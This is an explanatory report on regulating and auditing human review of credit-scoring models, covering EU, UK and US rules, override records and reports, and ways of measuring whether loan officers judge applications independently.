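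Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets rules for banks in the EU, told Bloomberg that the results of AI credit assessments "should be checked with humans". She wants checks at many points in the process as well as at the end, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Bankers should also be able to explain to customers and regulators how the AI reached its results. Her interview remarks don't bind banks, but the EBA has been meeting national supervisors about human oversight, so a bank that waits until December 2027 to act may hear from its own supervisor before then.

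Earlier checks make sense for credit because a reviewer at the end of the process sees only what the previous steps produced. If a tool misreads a payslip and the model scores the wrong income, an officer who looks only at the score and the extracted figures will see no inconsistency. Someone who compared the payslip with the extracted income before scoring would quickly catch the error.

### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

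The UK, by contrast, loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied since February 2026. Lenders no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent to let software make a significant decision, unless the decision relies on sensitive data. They still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

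Some lenders may not realise that the sensitive data rule applies to them. A lender that analyses bank transactions may see payments to a clinic or donations to a church, which can reveal an applicant's health or religion. If the lender's model uses that information, even as one factor among many, the stricter rules apply.

In exchange for the wider permission, UK lenders must provide safeguards after every significant decision that software makes alone. They have to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The main difference from the EU is that UK lenders don't have to justify automating the decision.

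The act also defines "solely", the word that caused difficulty in Europe. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Credit scoring is profiling, so a lender whose officer relied almost entirely on a score will find it harder to claim that the officer was meaningfully involved. The government can make regulations stating which kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

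The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had developed a similar test in its guidance on the old Article 22. The test is whether a person reviews the result before it takes effect and has the discretion to change it. Their involvement must be active, not just a token gesture. In its guidance on AI, the ICO adds that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation and should weigh it with other relevant information.

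Suppose a British lender refers applications with borderline credit scores to a loan officer. If the officer sees only the score and buttons to approve or decline, their involvement is probably not meaningful, because they have nothing else to weigh. It probably is meaningful if they can see the whole file, contact the applicant and approve the loan without a manager's permission. The case is harder if the officer has this access and authority but also a daily target of 100 files, which leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Under the ICO's test, the answer seems to depend on what the officer does in that time, which a lender would struggle to show without records of the reviews.

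British courts don't have to follow the Schufa judgment, because the Court of Justice delivered it after the UK had left the EU, but they can take it into account. Whether they follow it matters more to a British applicant who wants an explanation from the bureau than to one who is dealing with a lender, because an officer who merely repeats a bureau's score is probably not meaningfully involved in the decision, and the lender then owes the safeguards. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 helps a little, because a lender that refuses someone on the basis of a bureau's information must say so and name the bureau.

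### How the tests compare

| Rule | When it applies to a credit decision | What the applicant can ask for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software decides alone, or the lender draws strongly on an automated score | Human intervention, a hearing for their point of view, a challenge and, under Article 15, an explanation | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer decides | An explanation, a hearing for their point of view and a review | Applies from 20 November 2026 through national law |
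| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output | An explanation, but no review | Unclear until the classification applies in December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Information, representations, human intervention and a challenge | In force |

A weakness of both Article 22 and the British rules is that applicants have fewer rights the more a lender involves its officers. Someone refused by software can ask for a person to review the decision, while someone refused by an officer after a hurried but genuine review may have no statutory right to a second one. The drafters presumably assumed that one human decision was enough. That holds only if the officer's review was good, which the applicant can't check.

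The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this weakness because the rights it grants don't depend on what the loan officer did. It also gives lenders less reason to hire people merely to approve the software's results, since doing so removes none of the lender's duties under the directive.

Mortgage and business borrowers gain less from these changes. EU law requires a mortgage lender to tell a refused applicant if the decision was based on automated processing, but the right to human intervention depends on Article 22 of the GDPR. Mortgage applicants have weaker review rights than applicants for small consumer loans. A sole trader has rights under the GDPR, which protects individuals, but cannot use the Consumer Credit Directive for a business loan. A limited company generally has no rights under either law, even if the refusal was fully automated.

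## Records lenders keep of models and overrides

A lender that says its officers judge each application for themselves needs records to prove it and to find out whether overriding the score makes or loses money. Some records concern the model, such as tests of how well it predicts default, and others concern individual decisions, such as an officer's reason for an override. US bank supervisors gave their most detailed advice on override records in 1997 and withdrew it in April 2026.

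### The 1997 bulletin on overrides

The advice came in an appendix to the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which sorts overrides by reason:

- **Policy overrides** follow special rules that managers set for certain kinds of application. A bank might approve recent graduates who score below the cutoff because they have had little time to build a credit history.
- **Informational overrides** rest on facts that the model lacks, or has for only a few applicants. The OCC's examples are large deposits at the bank and sufficient collateral. The severance agreement in the German study would also count.
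- **Intuitive overrides** rest on "gut feeling".

An officer who makes a policy override applies a rule that managers wrote. A bank that recorded those overrides together with the officer's own would credit or blame the wrong person for the results.

The OCC told banks to set maximum override rates but gave no figure. The acceptable rate depended on the type of loan, on whether the score made the decision or only informed it, and on how far the bank had moved from human judgement to automation. The OCC worried that a bank with too many overrides had in effect stopped using its model. It accepted a temporary rise while a bank was switching to scoring, but it wanted banks to phase out any overrides they couldn't show were effective.

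A limit on overrides can also do harm. Officers who reach it in the third week of the month may refuse someone like the retiring husband even though his documents justify approval.

### How to count overrides

The OCC recommended these definitions:

high-side override rate = refusals above the cutoff ÷ all applicants above the cutoff

low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applicants below the cutoff

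If a bank refers applications that score between two cutoffs to loan officers, its override rate depends on which cutoff it uses. Banks commonly left this referral band out of the calculation, reasoning that officers had no recommendation to override there. The OCC called this practice inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides from the upper cutoff.

The difference can be large. In the earlier worked example, software approves applicants scoring 634 or more, refuses those below 571 and refers the rest. Suppose officers can reopen the automatic decisions and 10,000 people apply.

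| Score | Applicants | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 634 or more | 5,000 | Refused 150 |
| 571 to 633 | 2,500 | Approved 1,000 |
| Below 571 | 2,500 | Approved 50 |

The low-side override rate is 2% if the bank leaves out the band (50 of 2,500) and 21% if it follows the OCC and includes it (1,050 of 5,000). The high-side rate is 3% in both cases.

The OCC's method stops a bank from hiding weak lending in a wide band. But most of the 21% comes from officers following the policy, so the figure is weak evidence of whether they respect the cutoffs. A bank would do best to report both rates.

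### What an override report contains

The OCC wanted a special report on all overrides, sorted by reason, so that managers could check whether officers had followed the policy and how the loans had performed. The table below is an invented example for 300 low-side overrides. It uses the earlier figures of a 1,200 gain on each repaid loan and a 6,000 loss on each default, except that collateral halves the loss.

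| Recorded reason | Type | Loans | Defaults predicted from scores | Actual defaults | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large deposits at the bank | Informational | 120 | 34 | 17 | +180 |
| Good collateral | Informational | 80 | 23 | 20 | +150 |
| Recent-graduate programme | Policy | 60 | 17 | 15 | −600 |
| Gut feeling | Intuitive | 40 | 11 | 13 | −1,140 |

Customers with large deposits defaulted half as often as their scores predicted. Chance alone would typically change the number of defaults by about five, so the officers almost certainly knew something that wasn't in the model. The loans with collateral defaulted nearly as often as predicted but still made money, because the bank lost less on each default. A report that counted only defaults would not have shown that these loans were profitable.

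The 13 defaults among the gut-feeling loans don't prove that officers' instincts are worse than the score, since chance could easily account for two extra defaults. But the instincts didn't help either, and the loans lost money, so under the OCC's advice the bank should phase out such loans. Managers are accountable for the graduate programme, which may still prove worthwhile if the graduates stay with the bank.

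The bank can't fill in the last two columns for high-side overrides because it made no loans to observe. It can only count these overrides and check the reasons for them.

The report's usefulness also depends on officers entering their real reasons. An officer who overrides the score as a favour to a friend will probably choose a more acceptable reason from the menu than "gut feeling". Spot checks can catch a false claim that the applicant has large deposits, but not a true claim that had no effect on the decision.

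Such reports take a long time to produce because, according to the OCC, it normally takes up to 18 to 24 months after a loan is made to see whether the borrower is creditworthy. A bank therefore can't judge its December 2026 overrides until 2028. Large lenders should report at least quarterly, while smaller ones may need a year or more to collect enough loans.

The OCC also recommended that banks log events such as marketing campaigns and policy changes, which many didn't do. Without a log, a manager who sees defaults rise may not be able to tell whether the model or the lending strategy is responsible.

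### The 2011 guidance on model risk

In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. The guidance covered all the models that banks use, from credit scores to derivatives pricing. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

The guidance relied on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve explained in its cover letter that such challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator who reports to the head of lending may correctly find that a scorecard is out of date and still be unable to stop the bank from using it.

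Banks apply this principle mainly through validation, the work of checking that a model performs as expected. OCC (2011) said that people who neither built the model nor use it should generally do this work, and that banks should review each model at least once a year. Validation had three parts:

- Evaluating conceptual soundness, for example by checking whether the borrowers behind a scorecard resemble the bank's own applicants.
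- Ongoing monitoring of the data, the computer code and the way staff use the model.
- Outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened.

Outcomes analysis has to test both the ranking of applicants and the default rates. In an example from the 1997 bulletin, a scorecard originally had 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200. Later it had only 30, and the odds had also halved at every other score. The scorecard still ranked people just as well, but the share of bad accounts at 200 had roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%.

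The bank could deal with this by raising its cutoff. On the scale in the earlier example, where 40 points double the odds, raising it by 40 points would restore the old level of risk at the cutoff. If the odds had instead begun to rise less steeply with the score, the scorecard would have become worse at telling good borrowers from bad, and the bank might have needed a new one.

In 1997 the OCC mainly worried that officers would undermine the model, though it also told banks to check whether frequent overrides meant that the model was missing something. In the 2011 guidance, supervisors treated overrides as a sign that the model had limitations. If officers overrode it often, or if their overrides consistently improved the results, the bank probably needed to revise it. In the invented report, the bank should consider adding deposits to the scorecard, which would give officers less reason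 to override it.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. It also keeps validation and outcomes analysis, but is less strict about them. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, though an urgent business need can justify an earlier start with extra controls. How often they validate it after that depends on the model, and the guidance no longer calls for an annual review.

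The agencies cover documentation in one short paragraph. They say that adequate documentation helps a bank operate without interruption, track recommendations and exceptions, and fix faulty models. They don't list the records a bank should have or say how long to keep them.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may also need it if they rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The 1997 bulletin, by contrast, went to the chief executives of all national banks.

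The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank has never tracked its overrides therefore can't criticise it for ignoring the guidance. The examiner would have to show that the bank's lending was unsafe or illegal, which is harder without override records.

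The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, rescinded the agency's 1997 bulletin and the appendix. The new guidance has no passage on overriding credit scores. Its closest references are to "overlays", which are adjustments to a model's output, and to the value of feedback from users.

The guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a typical credit score but not to the AI tools that draft credit memos. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, which would probably leave out some of the German banks' systems if those banks were American. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

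Many lenders buy their models, and the seller may not reveal the code or the data. Under the guidance, a bank should still understand how such a model works, have someone validate it and compare its predictions with results.

### The November 2026 framework for examiners

The OCC addressed generative and agentic tools in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November 2026. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary drafting software. The framework, OCC (2026), sets out how examiners should evaluate banks' use of these systems, including in credit decisions. It is "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still covers other models.

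The OCC's main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers. They consider how serious and reversible the decision is, how it affects customers or finances, how autonomous the system is, how sensitive the data is, where the system came from, and whether anyone can explain its output. Tier 4, the lowest, is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 ("critical") and AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2 ("high").

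A tool can change tiers even if its model stays the same. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that new permissions can alter an agent's risk. The tool in the earlier example began by copying financial statements and ended up influencing risk ratings, so it should have moved up a tier. A bank would notice this only if it kept a record of each tool's approved purpose and compared it with how staff were actually using the tool.

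The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank acts on it from one who monitors a system and can step in. Both need expertise, information, authority and enough time. According to the National Law Review, a reviewer who does little more than click a button may not provide meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine the review.

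To show that its reviews are real, a bank could record which documents each loan officer opened, what they changed and how often they disagreed with the model's score. These records don't prove that an officer thought about the decisions, but an officer who approved a whole day's loans without opening any documents clearly wasn't reviewing them.

Neither 2026 document fully covers the arrangement in most of this report's examples, in which an officer works with an ordinary credit score. The April guidance covers the score but not how well the officer reviews it. The November framework sets out what a reviewer needs, but the OCC wrote it mainly for other systems. Examiners could sensibly ask the same questions about an officer and a scorecard, but the OCC hasn't told them to.

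The framework isn't binding, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It applies only to banks the OCC supervises. According to Steptoe, state bank supervisors issued an AI framework for their own examiners in September 2026.

### Overriding a rating under the Basel rules

Some large banks must keep override records because they use their own ratings to calculate their required capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. These banks need less capital for a borrower with a better rating, so an employee who improves a rating also lowers the bank's capital requirement. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, a chapter of the international banking rules that governments put into their own law, sets the minimum standards.

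A bank that uses a model to rate borrowers must have guidelines for monitoring cases where a person overrode the rating, left out a variable or changed an input. It must name who can approve overrides and track the performance of overridden ratings separately.

The reference to altered inputs matters because the officers Berg and colleagues studied got past the cutoff by changing what they entered. A report on overridden ratings would not have revealed this at the officers' bank, since every loan had a passing rating from the model.

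The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation also requires banks to analyse how overridden ratings performed, broken down by the person responsible for the override. This could reveal that borrowers upgraded by a particular officer keep defaulting. Most individuals make few overrides, however, so a bank would need several years of data to distinguish poor judgement from bad luck.

The Basel rules concern the rating, not the decision to lend. An officer who accepts a poor rating but approves the loan anyway has made a low-side override of the credit policy without overriding the rating. A bank can therefore comply with the capital rules without knowing how often its officers override the cutoff.

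### The United Kingdom's SS1/23

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in its 2023 supervisory statement SS1/23. These expectations have applied since May 2024 to banks and building societies with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements.

The PRA defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do, including methods whose output is qualitative. It also asks banks to consider applying the same controls to important rule-based calculations. A bank must make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk and assess itself against the principles every year. The parts on adjusting a model's output mostly cover corrections to its results in general, such as an extra margin for an uncertain economy, and apply less well to an officer's decision about one applicant.

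*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. That would make records of the process, such as error rates and counts of overrides by reason, more important than a signature on each file.

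| Document | What it covers | On overrides or reviewers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC bulletin, 1997 | Credit scoring at national banks | Types of override, maximum rates and reports by reason | Rescinded |
| Joint guidance, 2011 | All bank models | Track overrides, and treat a high rate as a sign of a weak model | Replaced |
| SR 26-2, April 2026 | Statistical models and other non-generative, non-agentic AI, mainly at banks above $30 billion | Nothing on overriding scores | Current, not enforceable |
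| OCC framework, November 2026 | Mainly generative and agentic AI at banks the OCC supervises | What a reviewer needs | Current, not enforceable |
| Basel rules | Ratings used to calculate capital | Named approvers and separate tracking | Binding through national law |
| SS1/23 | Models at UK banks with permission to use internal models for capital | Adjustments to a model's output | Current supervisory expectations |

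### How long lenders must keep application files

The rules on individual applications are binding, and they also cover lenders that aren't banks. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep the application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it, and the notice and reasons they sent. The minimum periods run from the date the lender tells the applicant its decision:

- Consumer credit: 25 months.
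- Businesses with revenue of $1 million or less: 12 months.
- Larger businesses: 60 days, or 12 months if the applicant asks in writing for the reasons or for the lender to keep the records.

A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the relevant records until the case ends. Under a separate rule, mortgage lenders must keep evidence that they checked the borrower's ability to repay for three years after the loan closes.

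These periods are short compared with the time it takes to discover a mistake. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender could lawfully destroy a consumer's file almost three years before the deadline. A small-business lender that deleted its files after 12 months would also lose its officers' reasons for overriding the model before it knew which loans had gone bad. A lender that wants to learn from its overrides has to keep records of them longer than the law requires.

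Regulation B requires a lender's file to contain the score, if the lender used it, and the reasons for a refusal. It doesn't require the lender to record that an officer departed from the score cutoff, so an outsider would need the lender's credit policy to identify an override.

In Europe, by contrast, the GDPR sets no fixed period for loan files but requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so a bank must be able to justify keeping a refused applicant's file. The AI Act will set a minimum, generally six months, for keeping the logs of high-risk systems.

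### The credit file when software drafted the memo

No US rule lists what a credit file must contain when a generative tool has written the memo, but existing rules imply some requirements. If an officer reads the draft while deciding on a loan, the lender probably has to keep it, because Regulation B requires lenders to keep written information used to evaluate an application. If the officer refuses the loan, the adverse action notice must give the actual reasons, so the file has to show which of the draft's points the officer relied on. The OCC's tiering factors include whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that would support such a notice.

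Suppose that a bakery with revenue of $900,000 applies for a loan. The software reads its accounts and drafts a favourable memo, which mentions that one hotel buys 40% of the bread. The officer phones the owner, learns that the hotel's contract ends in the spring, and refuses the loan. If the bank saves only the final memo, nobody can tell whether the software or the officer found the problem. To reconstruct the decision, the bank would need:

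- the bakery's original documents and the figures that the software extracted from them, including any corrections
- the software's draft as the officer received it, with the name and version of the tool
- the officer's changes, a note of the phone call, and the officer's reasons for the decision
- the names of the people who approved the decision, and the dates

These records would be just as useful if the officer had approved the loan and the bakery had defaulted. If the software had left a tax debt out of the memo, the original documents would show whether the officer could have found it. Without the software's draft, the officer would appear to have left the debt out.

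Keeping every record also creates risks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank's data controls may need to cover prompts, outputs and logs as well as the data it supplies. Greenberg Traurig lists sensitive information in prompts and logs among the OCC's concerns. A bank that saves every exchange between its officers and a drafting tool will have a detailed account of its customers' finances, and it must protect those exchanges as carefully as the loan file.

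### Lighter guidance or stricter

The agencies argue for lighter guidance on the grounds that banks differ. A community bank with one purchased scorecard doesn't need the validation department of a global bank, and a control that suits one may be useless at the other. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year. Detailed guidance also goes out of date, and banks may keep following it because they fear their examiners. For example, a maximum override rate can stop officers from correcting a model that is wrong.

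American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially those about AI agents. The November framework has since addressed some of these concerns, but only for examiners at one agency.

The critics' argument is stronger for overrides than for validation. A full validation is expensive, and doing it less often may do little harm if the model is stable and monitoring continues. An override report is inexpensive because the bank already has the score, the decision and the repayment record, and only needs to add the officer's reason. Unrecorded reasons are also hard to recover, since few officers will remember in 2028 why they approved someone in 2026.

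Large banks will probably keep tracking overrides because their systems already do it and capital rules may require it. The withdrawal of the 1997 bulletin matters more for small banks, which are less likely to have such systems and often rely more on their officers' judgement. Examiners who check for discrimination also compare overrides between groups of applicants, and a bank that has not recorded its reasons will find it hard to explain a difference.

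## How often reviewers depart from the score

An override rate is easy to calculate from a lender's records, but it measures only how often loan officers depart from the score, not how independent their judgment is. Officers who overturn 10% of the model's refusals may look more independent than those who overturn none, even if they have no good reason for many of those decisions. An officer who rarely departs from the score may have excellent reasons for doing so.

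### Two reviewers with different override rates

Suppose a model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, 750 of whom would repay. The recommendation is still sensible. In the earlier break-even example, the bank gains 1,200 on each repaid loan and loses 6,000 on each default, so it would lose an average of 600 per loan by approving them all. It can make money from this group only if a reviewer can tell who will repay.

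Reviewer A approves 100 of the applicants, chosen at random. Reviewer B approves 30, each because something in the file, such as a severance agreement, suggests that the score is too low.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 3% |
| Loans repaid | 75 | 28 |
| Loans in default | 25 | 2 |
| Gain on repaid loans | 90,000 | 33,600 |
| Loss on defaults | 150,000 | 12,000 |
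| Result | −60,000 | +21,600 |

A did no better than random choice would have, and the bank would have been 60,000 better off without A's review. B made money, although B also turned away 722 people who would have repaid. By override rate, though, A is more than three times as independent as B.

An override quota would make B's results worse. If B had to approve 100 applicants and chose the other 70 at random, B's gain of 21,600 would become a loss of about 23,000.

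A low departure rate is just as hard to interpret, as in the earlier example of two banks that each refused 98% of low scorers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point about applications that the model flags as uncertain.

The override rate can also be low because the departures happen elsewhere. The European bank's officers couldn't override a failing rating, so they changed the figures for the customer's debts and costs until the rating passed. In the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements on mortgage scoring, the researcher Dan Immergluck warned that lenders could leave discriminatory overrides to mortgage brokers and have few or none of their own.

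### Better measures of review

The most direct test of an officer's overrides is how the loans perform. Under the FDIC manual, examiners should expect managers to review reports that include loan performance. A's loans defaulted at 25%, just as the scores predicted, so A's choices added no information. Two of B's 30 loans defaulted (6.7%). Picking 30 of these applicants at random would produce two or fewer defaults only about 1% of the time, so B's result was probably not just luck.

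Reversals on appeal are another measure. If a second reviewer overturns many refusals on the same documents, the first reviewer probably missed something. Reversals based on new documents are weaker evidence, since the first reviewer never saw them. The reversal rate also depends on who appeals, and a second reviewer who knows the first decision may be reluctant to contradict a colleague.

A bank can choose which refusals to check instead of relying on appeals. Fifth Third Bank told the Federal Reserve in 2003 that a committee met weekly to review every mortgage the bank had refused to a minority applicant. Checking a random sample of all refusals would also include people who didn't know they could appeal.

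Time per case shows whether a proper review was possible. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers at the Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers in 2023 meet each applicant online for about 30 minutes. Officers in the study approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, which implies roughly 400 hours of meetings for the approved loans alone. Two minutes per file would be too short for this work, but an officer can still ask the wrong questions in a 30-minute meeting. It may be more revealing to check whether officers take longer when the documents conflict with the score.

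Laboratory researchers often ask people to make a decision before they see the model's advice and again afterward. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, lists two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their decision to match the advice.

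Suppose two officers each review 100 files. The first initially disagrees with the score on 20 files, then switches to agree with it on 15 of them. The second initially disagrees on five and does not switch on any. Both end up agreeing with the score on 95 files, but their switch fractions are 75% and 0%. A bank could measure the switch fraction by asking officers to record a provisional decision before they see the score, as some committees did in the BancaMia trial.

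### Seeded test cases

A lender can also test its reviewers with seeded cases, which are files containing an error the lender already knows about. For example, it could copy old applications, change the names, delete the limit on a credit card so that the score is wrongly lowered, and mix the copies into the officers' ordinary work. Some copies should have no error, because otherwise an officer who overrode every score would pass the test.

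| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of 20 wrong scores | 16 | 9 |
| Overrides of 20 correct scores | 2 | 9 |
| Override rate | 45% | 45% |

Reviewer C overrides 80% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. Reviewer D overrides 45% of scores whether they are right or wrong. Both have the same overall override rate, but D's review does not help identify errors.

The planted errors have to be errors of fact, because a default does not necessarily mean that the score was wrong. Among applicants with a 10% probability of default, one in ten is expected to default. The test also covers only the mistakes its designers thought of, and officers may learn to recognise the planted files.

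*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a US child-protection hotline where a technical fault caused the risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike a loan officer who sees only a score, they had other information about each case.

### Selective labels

A bank observes repayment only for the loans it grants, a problem known as selective labels. In the two-reviewer example, 750 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, but a real bank would not know that number. It would see whether B's 30 borrowers repaid but not whether the other 970 applicants would have, so it could not tell that B had refused 722 good borrowers.

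Selective labels can also lead a bank to set the wrong cutoff. In the earlier override report, the customers with large deposits had a low default rate. A manager who saw only that rate might decide the cutoff was too strict and lower it for everyone. The bank would then also lend to lower-scoring people without large deposits, who would probably default about as often as their scores predicted.

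One remedy is to assign cases to officers at random, so that each gets a similar mix of applicants. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 files this way. The stricter officer approves 400, of which 32 default (8%), and the more lenient one approves 500, of which 45 default (9%). The stricter officer has the lower default rate, but the lenient officer earns the bank 26,400 more by making 100 more loans with only 13 more defaults, a rate below break-even.

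This comparison depends on random assignment, because otherwise the bank might be giving its harder cases to its best officers. Even with random assignment, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The bank would need about 20,000 files per officer to be reasonably sure the difference was real, so the method suits teams and policies better than individuals.

Researchers can also use random assignment to study human review. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, a US lending platform that randomly selects some borrowers for verification by a person. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates than unverified borrowers with the same credit profile, and reviewers' changes predicted default beyond the AI's own prediction. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su et al. (2025) registered a bank trial to run until September 2026. They planned to give a randomly chosen group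 of officers an AI assistant, then compare approval rates and loan performance with those of the other officers.

FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a scoring company's advice to lenders, suggests another remedy for a bank with many high-side overrides, which is to approve a small portion of the loans its officers would refuse and see how they perform. If the model is right, the experiment costs nothing, because an applicant who scores 680 on the earlier scale has an expected profit of 857. If the officers are right and 30% of these people default, the bank loses an average of 960 per loan, a modest price for the information if it makes only 30 such loans. The bank should leave out cases where the officer found something specific, such as a forged payslip.

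The same experiment is harder to justify far below the cutoff, where many borrowers would end up with debts they can't pay. Lenders can instead check credit bureau files to see how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders. This covers only applicants another lender accepted, who may be better risks than the rest and may have borrowed on different terms.

### The old 10% guideline and recent rates

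In the 1990s, US bankers believed that examiners became suspicious when a lender overrode more than 10% of its scores, a guideline now only of historical interest. Compliance Action (1999), a newsletter for bank compliance staff, told a reader that, according to "the word on the street", examiners at the OCC at least were using the guideline to look for possible discrimination. It added that the guideline wasn't in the examination procedures and could change at any time, and advised lenders to start their own audit at an override rate of 5% or less.

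The newsletter was also wrong to say that a disproportionate number of low-side overrides (loans made despite the score's rejection) in collection proved that the system worked and the loan officer didn't. These loans should default more often than others. If they defaulted at 15% and the bank's other loans at 5%, they would be heavily overrepresented among its bad debts and still make money, since the break-even default rate is 16.7%.

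Lenders rarely publish override rates. The mortgage lender AmeriSave reports a referral rate on a web page for customers: about 23% of its applications went to manual underwriting, up from 18% in the previous quarter. Most of the referred applicants were self-employed or had credit scores between 580 and 620. The rise could simply mean that more such people applied, and the figure doesn't show what the underwriters decided.

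Chen and colleagues report a much higher figure from the Chinese lender, where the model had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. This is a share of approved loans, not of the model's refusals, so it isn't an override rate. For every 1,000 approved loans, 609 went against the model, so the low-side override rate would be about 30% if the model had refused 2,000 applicants in total and about 10% if it had refused 6,000.

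The company had brought officers back partly because its model was rejecting too many applicants. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the losses the model predicted. The company therefore planned for frequent overrides, so they don't show that its officers distrusted the model.

Officers also changed loan terms, which an override rate doesn't measure. The average approved credit line was about 162,000 yuan, compared with the model's recommendation of 127,000. The average interest rate was 14.5% instead of 18.2%, and the average term was about 25 months instead of 17.

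The Chinese figures cover only approved loans, so they omit applicants whom officers refused. US mortgage lenders report to the government when they refuse an applicant whom an automated system approved, though these data are most useful for comparing groups of applicants.

### How often managers changed a bank's risk ratings

Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied a more complete record of how staff changed a model's output. It contains 37,449 ratings that a large US bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each customer from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest). A manager then reviewed the file and set a final rating, which the bank used in its loan decisions.

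The managers could raise or lower a rating by more than one step. They could consider things outside the scorecard, such as how the firm's owners had behaved in an earlier downturn. They could also change the inputs, for example by using the bank's own valuation of a firm's property, but the data don't show how often they did this. The bank assessed these managers on the amount of risk it took, and assessed the other employees, who found new customers, on the number of deals.

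The managers changed about 45% of the ratings, moving 28.2% towards higher risk and 16.9% towards lower risk. This share isn't comparable with the old 10% guideline, because a changed rating affects the lending decision only if it moves the firm across the cutoff. Most changes were small. Of the 13,149 cases that the scorecard rated 9, the most common rating, managers left 7,671 alone and moved 4,437 by one or two steps.

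Harding and Vasconcelos then trained algorithms to predict the manager's final rating from the scorecard's rating and 25 other facts about the firm and the loan. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. It predicted the exact final rating 95.9% of the time, while repeating the scorecard's rating would have been right 54.8% of the time. Without the scorecard's rating as an input, the random forest was still right 94.6% of the time.

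The managers' changes were therefore far from arbitrary, and they seem to have depended little on information that only the managers had. Adding facts such as the industry and the quality of a firm's management to the scorecard rating and financial data improved accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

The 95.9% may overstate how well the algorithm would do with new customers. The average firm appears in the data more than eight times, and some appear more than 50 times. If the training data included some of a firm's ratings, the algorithm could have learned what that firm usually received.

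Harding and Vasconcelos trained a separate model on each year's data to predict the managers' ratings, and accuracy rose from 91.2% in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018, with a few dips. They suggest that managers were using less discretion, either because the scorecard had improved or because managers had come to rely on it more. However, a manager who always rated restaurants one step riskier than the scorecard did would be perfectly predictable while overriding every score. The study doesn't give the share of ratings that managers changed each year, so we can't tell whether managers departed from the scorecard less often.

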